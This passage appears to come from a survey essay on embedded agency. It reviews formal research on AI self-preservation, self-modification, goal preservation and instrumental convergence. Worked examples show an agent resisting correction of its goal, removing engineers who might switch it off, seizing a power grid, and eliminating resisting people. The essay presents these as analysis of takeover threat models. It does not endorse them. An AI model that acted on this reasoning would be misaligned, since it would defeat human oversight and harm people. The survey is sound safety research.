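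Ring and Orseau define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 for each step in which it still has its original code and 0 otherwise. They compare other agents with it to see how far mortality would change them. In one special case, an agent that maximises reward behaves exactly like the survival agent. This agent can set its own reward signal to the maximum, and the only program it could turn into is a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to 0. It therefore gets 1 for each step with its original code and 0 for each step as the simpleton, just as the survival agent does.

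The agent in the hazard example is effectively a survival agent, since it earns 1 for every step it works. The figure of 229 idle steps applies to goals whose value grows in proportion to running time, and many goals don't work that way. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, for example, can achieve its goal only once. It might go straight for the goal, or it might first look for a safe state, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". Their knowledge-seeking agent also has to keep its code intact to keep choosing well, but they argue that it can't be reduced to a survival agent. Even with its code intact, it still has to seek out things it doesn't know, which may be dangerous.

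Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. Their agents are also only partly embedded. The agent's code is in the environment, which might overwrite it, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the code. The model therefore includes threats to the code, such as a virus, but not threats to the hardware that runs it, such as a power cut.

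### The anvil problem

Ring and Orseau's agents guard their code because their value formula refers to it. Running on a breakable computer does not by itself change the formula, so an approximation of AIXI on such a computer would still plan with the "max".

This causes the *anvil problem*, in which a robot running something like AIXI considers dropping an anvil on its own computer, perhaps to see what happens. None of AIXI's hypotheses allows the anvil to destroy the process that selects its actions. *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" as one of three signs that AIXI is Cartesian, and argues that AIXI is a poor foundation for artificial intelligence because it is Cartesian, not because it is impossible to compute.

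Orseau qualifies this problem in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013). A dualistic agent can treat its body, including its sensors and effectors, as part of the environment, so it can predict that an anvil will crush them and that it will receive no more information or reward. Orseau considers the usual framework quite safe as long as the robot's skull and brain are unbreakable, do not age, and are unaffected by things such as heat or a magnetic field. Without those assumptions, the agent may compute its actions differently from how it assumed it would.

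*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds a second qualification. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to one possible percept and 0.45 to the only other one, the remaining 0.05 is the probability that it receives no more percepts. The paper interprets this shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the probability of its own death, and shows that one can equally well model death as a state with zero reward.

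So AIXI can expect its rewards to end, and if they are otherwise positive, it has a reason to prevent that. But it has no way to expect that it will choose badly later. An anvil that flattens everything is therefore an easier case for AIXI than a magnet that scrambles it. Orseau mentions a still harder case, in which the environment edits the agent's memory of its past. He says it appears difficult for an agent to notice such a change at all.

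### Attempts to put the agent into its own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter analyse the direct repair, which is to make the hypotheses predict actions as well as percepts. They call the resulting agent joint AIXI. In principle it could find a pattern such as "near magnets, the actions become random", which ordinary AIXI can't express.

However, joint AIXI can fail even on a much simpler pattern, in which each percept copies the last action. This result is based on an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence when an adversary picks the others. Only uncomputable action sequences cause the failure. Rescaling the probabilities helps in deterministic environments, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

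The rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1, which also removes the shortfall that *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* interprets as the agent's expectation of death. Designers could avoid this by adding a special percept that means "dead", but the agent would have to learn about a percept it could never use, because receiving it would mean the agent was dead.

Joint AIXI also treats its own choices as evidence about the world. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it presses the left button 90% of the time and the button is harmless. Under the second, it presses the left button 10% of the time and the button destroys its computer. When it considers pressing the button, it updates as if it had already done so, and the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%. The button therefore looks safer because the agent is considering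 pressing it. Ordinary AIXI would stay at 50%. The update may be reasonable if, for example, designers give cautious programs to robots that work in dangerous places, but it would be an odd basis for deciding whether to press a button that might destroy the agent's computer.

Even a joint AIXI with perfect predictions would step next to the magnet. Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI as the best policy for its beliefs, and they calculate that policy by alternating sums and maxima, as before. The agent may predict that its later actions will be random, but it still plans as if it will take the best ones. This doesn't contradict their theorems, none of which is about self-preservation. But it does show that an agent that predicts its own actions won't protect itself unless it uses those predictions when planning.

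*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further by giving its agents beliefs about "universes" rather than environments. A universe is a full account of how everything develops, including the agent and how it learns. The agent predicts its percepts and its own actions together, and updates on both. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*, its predictions converge to the truth.

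The condition is hard to meet because an agent's hypotheses must include universes containing an agent as complex as itself. The paper meets it by using a reflective oracle, the device behind reflective AIXI, to let such agents give consistent answers about one another and themselves. This again requires unlimited computation, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that such agents are therefore assumed to know every consequence of their beliefs. Real machines break partly because they are limited, so a theory of unlimited agents leaves out much of what makes an embedded agent vulnerable.

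A universe in this sense can contain a magnet that changes how the agent behaves. An agent that looks one step ahead and relies on its predictions for everything after that would value the magnet correctly, much as in Ring and Orseau's second formula. One that plans its later actions with a "max" would repeat joint AIXI's mistake. The framework's purpose, however, is to explain how similar agents can predict each other and cooperate.

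Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes agents that learn a model of their own calculations of future value. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses such self-models to let an agent with limited computing resources work out what an increase in those resources would be worth. Damage is a decrease in resources, so the same method should let the agent estimate its own vulnerability. It would need only a record of how well things tend to go in different hardware conditions, not a complete theory of its hardware. However, the agent can't learn about its own destruction this way, because it can't collect examples of it.

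### Learning from near-misses

AIXI might be able to learn from near-misses instead. Suppose it controls a robot that carries its computer in a box on its back. The robot once lost part of its view when it dented its camera, and once lost the use of an arm when the arm jammed. The rule "damage to a part takes away what the part does" fits both events. The same rule with an exception for the box also fits, but it is longer. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, so it would tend to expect that crushing the box would take away some ability too. A dualistic agent could learn in this way to protect its computer without knowing that its thinking happens there.

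Ring and Orseau analyse an extreme near-miss, in which a certain action makes the environment delete the agent's program for one step and restore it on the next. They argue that a survival agent that has become confident enough of this will never try the action again. If the environment later changes and the action becomes harmless, the agent will never find out, so a near-miss can leave it more cautious than it needs to be.

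The survival agent learns this lesson because its observations include its current code, so it can see that the code has disappeared. A dualistic agent does not observe its code. It receives nothing while its computer is down, and the next percept arrives when the computer restarts, perhaps showing that the clock has jumped forward by an hour. If it lost reward during that hour, it will learn to avoid whatever led to the jump, but it will have little reason to suspect that a slightly different action would be its last.

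Surviving near-misses can make an agent less cautious. For example, an agent might consider two hypotheses equally likely, that power surges are harmless or that each one has a 50% chance of destroying it. After ten surges, the agent is still running. If the second hypothesis were true, the chance of this would be only 1 in 1,024, so the agent is now 99.9% sure that surges are harmless. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds that, more generally, a universal agent's belief that it will survive tends to increase over time. Surviving ten surges is real evidence that they are mild, but any agents that surges destroyed are no longer running to provide evidence of the danger.

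Engineers use resets to let a program learn from fatal mistakes. The master's thesis *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) lists the conditions under which reinforcement learning, the standard method of learning by trial and error, is fully applicable. Among other things, nothing may destroy the agent or change its sensors, actuators or learning algorithm, and no single action may leave it permanently more than slightly worse off. Robots break these conditions, so most of their training happens in simulation, where a robot can fall down the stairs many times and start again. The learning program survives each time the simulated robot is destroyed, so the resulting policy can be very careful around stairs. But it will be careful only about dangers included in the simulation. A simulation that leaves out the robot's processor can't teach it to keep the processor cool.

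Miles therefore proposes a model in which the environment can change or destroy the agent's sensors, actuators and "brain". Standard learning methods fail to converge on several small test problems of this type. On some of these problems, his own algorithm, "just-copy-it", learns to accept helpful changes to itself and avoid harmful ones, though only in ideal conditions. This progress is modest, but it suggests that a learner has to acquire caution about its own machinery separately, even when the rest of the task is easy.

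People mostly learn that they are mortal from what happens to others, and this also seems the most promising way for a machine to learn it. A dualistic agent such as AIXI can watch an anvil flatten another robot, but it can't conclude that an anvil could destroy it, because none of its hypotheses represents it as an object in the world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* assume they are part of the universe they are predicting, and their preference for simple hypotheses favours universes in which similar agents work in similar ways. The paper uses this to infer what other agents will do, but the same reasoning would let an agent infer from a neighbour's burnt-out server that its own could burn out too.

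The paper also proposes its agents as a theoretical model for current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which likewise predict actions and percepts together. These models can learn about other machines' failures even more easily, because the text they are trained on includes many accounts of crashed servers and dead batteries. They can therefore know that computers fail without having come close to failing themselves. Only tests can settle whether a given model applies this knowledge to the computer it runs on, and acts on it when someone is about to switch that computer off.

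## Why an embedded agent improves itself, and what holds it back

An embedded agent can improve itself by rewriting its program to run faster or by adding processors to its machine. Either change would help with almost any goal that takes thought, so the argument for self-improvement resembles the argument for self-protection. But rewriting carries an extra risk, because the changed agent may no longer pursue the same goal.

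### Where computing power comes from

AIXI has unlimited computing power, and its equation includes no penalty for time spent thinking. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), point out that a real agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act. Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality* is more practical because the aim is to find the best program for a particular machine. The program gets a fixed slice of time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the machine may take a default action while the program continues calculating in the next slice.

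Orseau and Ring extend this to programs that can rewrite themselves. At each step, the program outputs an action and the program that will run next, within limits on computation steps and memory. Such an agent can learn to use its time and memory better, but it can't raise either limit by acting in the world, because both are constants in the definition.

An embedded agent's computing power consists of chips, electricity and cooling, all of which have other uses. Suppose the route planner for the fleet of lorries acquires a self-model, and so learns that it runs on one server and could run on more. The lorries burn 100,000 litres of fuel a day. Each time the number of servers doubles, the planner can find routes that burn 1% less, and each server uses the energy in 10 litres of fuel a day.

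If the goal counts all the energy used, the planner should keep doubling its servers until it has 128. The next doubling would save about 930 litres a day but use an extra 1,280. If the goal counts only the lorries' fuel, every further doubling brings some gain, however small, so the planner has a reason to take all the electricity it can get. A dualistic planner with the same goal would have no reason to add a second server.

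### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro starts from a system that chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Some of the actions it can take change its own software or hardware, and so affect everything it does afterwards. If the chess robot finds a faster way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that the robot needs to make each improvement only once but benefits from it for the rest of its working life, so it gains most by improving early.

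In the hazard example from the previous section, a rewrite that makes the agent 10% faster would raise the value of its remaining work from 100 to 110, which justifies spending up to 9 idle steps on it. Once the agent has cut its hazard from 1% to 0.1%, the same rewrite justifies up to 95 idle steps. An agent that has made itself safer therefore has much more reason to improve itself.

The robot's mistakes in rewriting itself last as long as its improvements, so a rewrite that subtly changes its goal may lead it to act against its present goal for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves in detail and to state their goals explicitly before changing anything.

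He also expects them to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Economic competition and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor currently exploits, but a self-improving AI would look for every weakness it could remove without using too many resources.

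Omohundro thinks it is hopeless to try to prevent self-improvement. A system that can't edit its own code might build a second program to do the calculations, or it might add a layer of instructions on top of its code and improve those. Even if an agent can get around a barrier, the barrier can still work if getting around it takes more steps than the improvement is worth. If it takes 200 steps, the agent with the 0.1% hazard won't do it for a 10% gain in speed, but it would do it to double its speed, which is worth up to 692 idle steps. Barriers are therefore least reliable where the possible gains are largest.

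### An agent that the environment computes

Omohundro's argument is informal. Orseau and Ring offer a formal model in which the agent's machine is as much a part of the world as everything else. In their earlier models, a device outside the environment ran the agent's code. Here the environment runs it, and the best agent is

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

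The agent's starting program is π₁, and Π with the superscript *l̃* is the set of programs at most *l̃* bits long. At each later step *t*, πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the environment contains. The history before step *t* is π with the subscript <*t*, and the subscript 1:*t* means the history includes step *t*. The environment ρ gives the probability of each possible next content. The utility *u* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the history so far, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*, where the weights sum to 1. *V* is the expected total weighted utility from that point on, and π\* is the starting program that maximizes *V*.

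The equation has no separate actions or observations, and it maximises only once, over starting programs. After that, the environment determines what happens to the bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers who write the first program make a genuine choice, and even they are part of the environment.

The model no longer limits computing time, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. The limit on length applies only to the first program, and represents how many bits the programmers are willing to write. From the second step on, the agent can be as large as the environment allows. According to Orseau and Ring, one advantage of the model is that an agent can improve the physical device that computes it, an effect that AIXI can neither predict nor control.

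One example is a world like Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and gets a utility of 1 for each step in which the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best starting program may need to learn about its surroundings and avoid the gliders.

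In this model, whether the best program seeks more computing power depends on its environment and its utility function. If no gliders ever come, the heart could be a block of four cells, which never changes if nothing touches it, and the best program would do nothing. If utility is instead the number of live cells in the whole grid, which Orseau and Ring also consider, the best program will probably spread, but mainly because spreading is its goal. Computing power becomes an instrumental goal only between these extremes, for example when the gliders are hard to predict and a larger pattern could predict them better.

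No agent can do well in every environment that can read its code, because one such environment gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and all other agents a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring therefore need to know what ρ is like in our universe before they can say what the best program does, and they admit that they know very little about this.

Demski and Garrabrant object that the definition depends on a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. An agent inside the world can't do this. The equation can identify a good agent without showing how that agent should reason about improving itself.

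### Rewriting the goal

Everitt and colleagues address part of that question by asking when an agent would change its own goal. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and the paper compares three ways an agent could do so.

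A *hedonistic* agent scores each future situation with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its actions from the policy it will have after the change. Suppose the agent expects to win 60 of its next 100 games if it stays as it is, but only 5 after the change, because it would then have no reason to prefer one move to another. If each win counts as 1, the agents value the two options as follows.

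| Agent | Leave the goal alone | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | 60 | 5 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal unchanged. The hedonistic agent types the command. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident or damage its own circuits. Everitt and colleagues say that agents with a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant. An agent with an accurate self-model can also be ignorant if its value function doesn't use that model, as with joint AIXI and the magnet.

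The paper proves a general version of this for realistic agents. The agent must start with a perfectly optimal policy and know what each possible change would do. Its beliefs and utility function must also be *modification-independent*, meaning that a change to the agent matters only through the actions it leads to. Under these assumptions, whatever program the agent later runs chooses as well as the original program would have, judged by the original goal. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches.

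An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) required the agent to change itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this condition, so their agent can make changes that bring no gain, but those changes are harmless.

The theorem supports Omohundro's claim about preserving goals, but not his claim about self-improvement. In this model, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history, and the time it takes to apply the rule doesn't matter. The agent may replace its program with a faster one, but it has no reason to, because its policy was optimal from the start.

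Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because an agent has to store its goal in the world. An agent might have the odd goal of storing a different goal. It might delete part of a very large utility function to free up memory. It might also give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats, a suggestion he credits to Carl Shulman. The first and third break the assumption of modification-independence, and the second concerns memory, which the theorem leaves out. Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third seems the most realistic, since it needs only a rival that can inspect the agent's code.

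Goal preservation also causes problems for the people who build the agent. If they give a realistic agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they design it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its current goal. It may also remove any tendency to act randomly, even though it needs to explore to learn how the world works.

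### Agents that make mistakes

A real embedded agent can't meet the theorem's first condition, because limited computing power leads to imperfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied a realistic agent whose choices fall short of the best possible total by up to a small amount ε. It discounts later rewards by γ per step, and can earn at most 1 per step. By step *t*, self-modification can reduce the value it expects from then on by as much as

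$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The second term is the most the agent could earn from any point on, so losing that much means losing everything. The first term grows exponentially because the agent gives so little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99, the most it can earn is 100. If it tolerates a loss of 1, it may accept a rewrite that causes no harm for about 460 steps and then eliminates all later reward, because a loss of 100 at that point counts as only 1 at the start. With γ = 0.9 and the same 1% tolerance, this could happen after about 45 steps.

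Tětek and colleagues found that other kinds of error don't grow in this way. An agent that optimises perfectly but misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01 loses at most 2 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, however long it runs. This is because it avoids changes that look worse according to its goal, which is close to the right one. Agents that have a slightly inaccurate world-model or are too impatient also don't get steadily worse.

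These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. Their agent can change itself in any way at any time, and nobody corrects it. It is also still dualistic and changes itself through special actions, partly because it is unclear what would count as self-modification without a clear boundary between agent and environment.

If the people relying on the agent discounted the future as steeply as it does, they would lose only ε by their own standards. The result matters when they care about the long run and gave the agent a discount rate only to make its calculations manageable. A brief lapse of attention can then do lasting damage to the goal. So although a perfect agent would preserve its goal, an imperfect one might not, even if it tried.

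### Trusting a successor

An agent that knew it made mistakes would want to check a rewrite of itself before installing it. It can't calculate the effects exactly, because it is smaller than its world and a complete model of itself would be as large as the agent. It could instead run the new version as a copy and measure how well the copy performs. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* notes that improvement is impossible without a way to measure it.

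Measurement is also a problem because of *Goodhart's law*, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss. A measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. Suppose an agent tests a thousand candidate rewrites, and luck accounts for half of the variation in their scores. If the best candidate scores 20 points above average, the agent should expect a real advantage of about 10. The agent can correct for luck with ordinary statistics, but it is much harder to correct for a candidate that does well on the tests and badly elsewhere. A wide enough search may turn up programs that behave well only while the agent is testing them.

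The agent also can't check every decision of a smarter successor in advance. If it could work out those decisions itself, it would gain little from the successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare the agent to a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city but leaves the details until she gets there. They use the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning that justifies trusting a successor whose decisions the agent can't check in advance.

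Löb's theorem also limits such trust for an agent that relies on proof. Suppose the agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be good, and the successor will act only on what it can prove. The agent must then prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same rules of proof, the agent has to prove that its own rules never lead to a false conclusion. But by Löb's theorem, rules that can prove this for every statement can also prove every statement, including false ones. The agent therefore can't consistently trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

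An agent can also go wrong by trusting its future self without proof. If it has to press a button at some point, it might reason each day that it can safely leave this until later, and so never press it. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant knew of solutions only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any result above a threshold.

"Embedded Agency" argues that building a successor is not deeply different from staying the same agent over time, because an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment. The problem of trusting a more capable successor therefore arises for any agent that expects to learn a great deal, even if it never edits its code. But people install software updates and hire cleverer colleagues without proof that all will go well. An agent that accepts some risk can do the same, so these difficulties would make self-improvement harder but would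 rarely rule it out.

### Rewriting the program or buying servers

No known way of preserving a goal is perfect. A rival might trick the agent into a harmful change, or small errors might build up unnoticed. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. The agent may still accept the risk. If a ruined goal is worth nothing, a rewrite that increases what the agent achieves by 10% multiplies its expected value by 1.1 × 0.99, or 1.089. The agent should reject any rewrite that gains less than about 1%, so if the improvements get smaller over time, it will eventually stop rewriting itself.

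Suppose the agent can instead buy more servers of the same kind. They increase what it achieves by only 9%, but they don't change its program, so they don't risk ruining its goal. They therefore multiply its expected value by 1.09, slightly more than the rewrite does. If the rewrite's chance of ruining the goal is 10% rather than 1%, the rewrite is worse than doing nothing, while the value of the servers is unchanged.

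Adding hardware poses some risk to the agent's goal. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a powerful search can create sub-agents with goals of their own, perhaps by accident, and that the resulting problems may not appear until the search is powerful enough. The same program might therefore behave differently on a hundred times as many processors. If the agent spreads across several sites, it also has to trust its copies. Still, it can add servers a few at a time and remove them if something goes wrong, and it doesn't have to trust a mind with unfamiliar reasoning.

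These difficulties would probably slow a careful agent somewhat, because chips and power stations take time to build and extra servers bring diminishing returns, as they did for the route planner. But the main effect would be to change how the agent improves itself. The difficulties don't restrain an ignorant agent, because it doesn't foresee what a rewrite would do to it.

An embedded agent can do more with the machine it already has by making its program more efficient. If it avoids changing its program because the change might alter its goal, it needs more chips and electricity to improve. An agent that puts more weight on keeping its goal intact may therefore have more reason to take resources from the world around it.

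## From protecting itself to changing the whole environment

An agent can protect its server with a backup battery and a locked door, and it can buy processors like any other customer. Little of the world has to change for either. The argument for drastic global change is that the same reasons keep pushing the agent further outward. Pieced together from Omohundro, Bostrom and later writers, it has five premises:

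1. Things that could stop the agent, and things it could use, lie everywhere in its environment.
2. Removing those threats and using those resources would help with its goal.
3. The gain does not run out, so each further step outward still helps.
4. The agent can bear the cost, including the risk that others fight back.
5. Nothing in the goal forbids it.

If all five are true of an agent, it does best by changing most of its environment.

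### Threats and resources

Most threats to a server are close to it, such as failing disks, power cuts and people with keys to the building. A desert on another continent doesn't threaten it. Resources are more widespread, and in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that a powerful agent would spare a place only if taking the resources there used up more than it gained. They attribute to Frank Tipler the view that resources may be so plentiful that such an agent needn't bother with the places where people live. They reply that resources elsewhere give the agent a reason to go there as well, but no reason to leave anything behind.

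Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living things on it hold another 100 million joules on average. That sunlight averages about 116 watts, so five square metres of perfect solar panels could run a 500-watt server. The living things hold only as much energy as ten days of sunlight. An agent looking for energy would therefore gain much more from covering the ground with panels than from burning a forest, but either would destroy the forest.

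Removing threats can also backfire, because an embedded agent depends on its surroundings. The engineer who can unplug the server also replaces its failed disks. Suppose engineers add 0.1 percentage points to the agent's hazard by occasionally switching it off for good, but prevent faults that would add 0.5 points. Removing the engineers would then raise the hazard by 0.4 points. A dualistic agent needs no repairs, so this reason for restraint applies only to embedded agents.

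J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser make the broader claim that intelligent machines will cooperate with people because trade is useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade as long as trade gains it more than force would, but they expect this to hold only while the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. On this view, the engineer is safe until the agent can make and install its own disks.

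### Rising returns and stopping points

In the earlier hazard example, an agent earns 1 for each step it works and expects to run for 1/*h* steps, where *h* is the hazard. Suppose its hazard is 1%, with 0.8% from faults in its own machine, 0.1% from people in the building and 0.1% from the rest of the world. If it first removes the hazard from the rest of the world, its total hazard falls to 0.9% and its expected life rises from 100 steps to 111, a gain of 11. If it first repairs its own machine, its total hazard falls to 0.2% and its expected life rises to 500 steps. Removing the hazard from the rest of the world then cuts the total to 0.1% and raises its expected life to 1,000 steps, a gain of 500.

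The distant threat is equally large in both cases, but removing it is now 45 times as valuable because nothing nearby is likely to stop the agent first. The value of a small cut in the hazard *h* is proportional to 1/*h*², so an agent with an open-ended goal has more reason to remove remote dangers as it becomes safer. This is the most direct way for self-protection to lead to global change, and it applies only to embedded agents, since a dualistic agent has no hazard to reduce.

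Whether the agent ever stops making itself safer depends on how quickly further improvements get harder. Halving the hazard *h* doubles the agent's expected life, so it is worth up to about 0.69/*h* idle steps, or 69% of the life the agent currently expects. Suppose the first halving, from 1% to 0.5%, takes 10 steps, and each later one takes three times as long as the one before. The agent should then make five halvings and stop at a hazard of about 0.03%, because the sixth would take 2,430 steps and be worth at most 2,217.

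If each halving takes only twice as long as the last, the agent can always expect to earn more by taking one more precaution before it starts work. But if it always does so, it never earns anything. A real agent would presumably work and take precautions at the same time, but the example shows that an open-ended goal can leave an agent with no best plan.

Impatience and deadlines change this. With a discount rate of 0.99, the total reward can never exceed 100, even for an agent that runs forever. The value of running with hazard *h* is

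$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\,(1-h)}.$$

The next table shows how much the same two cuts in the hazard raise expected reward for three kinds of goal, not counting any losses from making the cuts.

| Goal | From 1.0% to 0.9% | From 0.2% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 11 | 500 |
| Open-ended, discount rate 0.99 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Task ends after 50 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Returns still rise in the lower two rows, but they can't rise far. The impatient agent already expects a return of 91 at a hazard of 0.1%, so removing the hazard entirely could add only 9.

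Some goals are also easy to satisfy. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology or hoarding resources would be irrational, because that would delay the milk.

The milk example depends on the words "as soon as possible". An agent that only wanted to be sure it had delivered the milk, no matter when, might be 99.9% sure and still gain slightly from checking again or posting a guard. It would keep going if further effort had no downside. A limit on the gain stops an agent only when further effort also has some downside.

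Another way to create a stopping point is to build an agent that accepts any plan above a certain threshold, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing". If 99% is good enough, the agent doesn't need a guard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because building a second, powerful agent without such a limit would also pass the threshold, and a satisficing agent has no reason to avoid such drastic measures.

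### The risk of provoking others

Suppose the agent can cut its hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% per step only by seizing control of the electricity grid. People will resist, and if the attempt fails they will destroy the agent. This threat deters the agent less the more it cares about the distant future. With an open-ended goal, the agent should try if the chance of failure is below 50%, because success doubles its expected life. With a discount rate of 0.99, the limit falls to about 8%, and with 50 steps left to work it falls to about 2%.

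An agent can also have a motive to attack people because they would resist it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out, without endorsing it, a typical argument that AI would cause human extinction. In one step of the argument, people would object to many changes to the environment even if they could survive them, so an agent might find it useful to remove those people in advance. This is more plausible if people would threaten the agent whatever it did, for example by switching off one agent in a thousand at every step for reasons of their own. If they act only when provoked, the agent can avoid the danger by leaving them alone.

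Gallow argues that we can't say the drawbacks of all this would be small for a superintelligent agent without assuming something about its desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. Being a billionaire, for example, would help most people with their goals, but few try to become one, because they value the time it would take more than the money. The argument is sound for drawbacks such as lost time. It is weaker for the risk of failure, which depends on ability. An agent that is better at seizing a power grid is less likely to be destroyed in the attempt, whatever it wants.

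Tarsney suggests when power would be worth the risk of seeking it. Absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility, and almost absolute power is almost as good. An agent with a real chance of getting it may therefore make large sacrifices, unless it already expects to do well without it. In a world like the present one, with many centres of power, even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything close to this. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out other attractive options, such as a quiet private life, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts little there.

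One agent can also have power without reducing another's. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza and are all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, as is usually the case with electricity grids.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a formal model of an agent that takes resources. The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be a fuel, a material, a machine or a technique. One region can affect another only by changing the agent's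 stock of resources.

When the agent halts, each region has a utility that depends on its final state. The agent chooses the sequence of actions that maximises the sum of these utilities. It knows all the rules, and nothing happens by chance. Only the final state counts, so there is no penalty for delay. These assumptions already remove several of the doubts about whether the agent's effort would be worthwhile.

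The theorems use a "cheap lunch", a way of acting in a region that always gives back the resources put into it and at some point yields more. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually return the energy it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what state a region is in, and can take a cheap lunch there using only resources that its best strategy leaves free. Then taking the lunch is also a best strategy, because extra resources never do harm in this model.

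A stronger theorem applies if the resources from that region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. In that case every best strategy takes something from the region. The result also covers regions the agent does care about, up to a point. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. Let *u* be the most utility it can get elsewhere without the region's resources, and *U*(*b*) the utility of a strategy *b* that uses them elsewhere. Every best strategy takes something from the region if a suitable cheap lunch can supply *b* and

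$$U(b) > u + \Delta.$$

If the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without using the region and 130 by using it, a concern for the region worth 20 will not protect the region, because the agent gains 30 by using it. If the concern is worth 30 or more, the theorem no longer applies.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes at least one action that yields a new resource, so picking one apple in an orchard would count. Drastic global change requires the agent to take nearly everything, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a more specific example, called the Bit Universe, to address that case.

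In the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits that are 0, 1 or X. The agent can "burn" a 0 or a 1, permanently turning it into an X and gaining one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region. If a region has a weight of zero and there are enough 0s elsewhere to flip, every best strategy burns all of that region's bits, or all but one.

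For example, suppose people live in a garden whose bits are 1011, and they like it exactly as it is. The only other region is a factory, which is 0000, and each 1 in the factory is worth 3 to the agent. If each 1 in the garden is worth 1, the agent does best by burning the whole garden and using the energy to turn all the factory's bits into 1s, for a total of 12. If each 1 in the garden is worth 4, the agent burns part of the factory instead and changes the garden to 1111, for a total of 19. In both cases, the people lose the garden they liked.

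Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent won't leave the human region alone, whatever its values are. This is true of agents that count 1s, but the general model allows any utility function for a region, including one that values 1011 highly and every other pattern little. An agent with that function would leave the garden as it was unless it could gain more elsewhere than the garden was worth. The Bit Universe shows that caring about a region is different from wanting what its inhabitants want, but it does not show that every possible agent would interfere.

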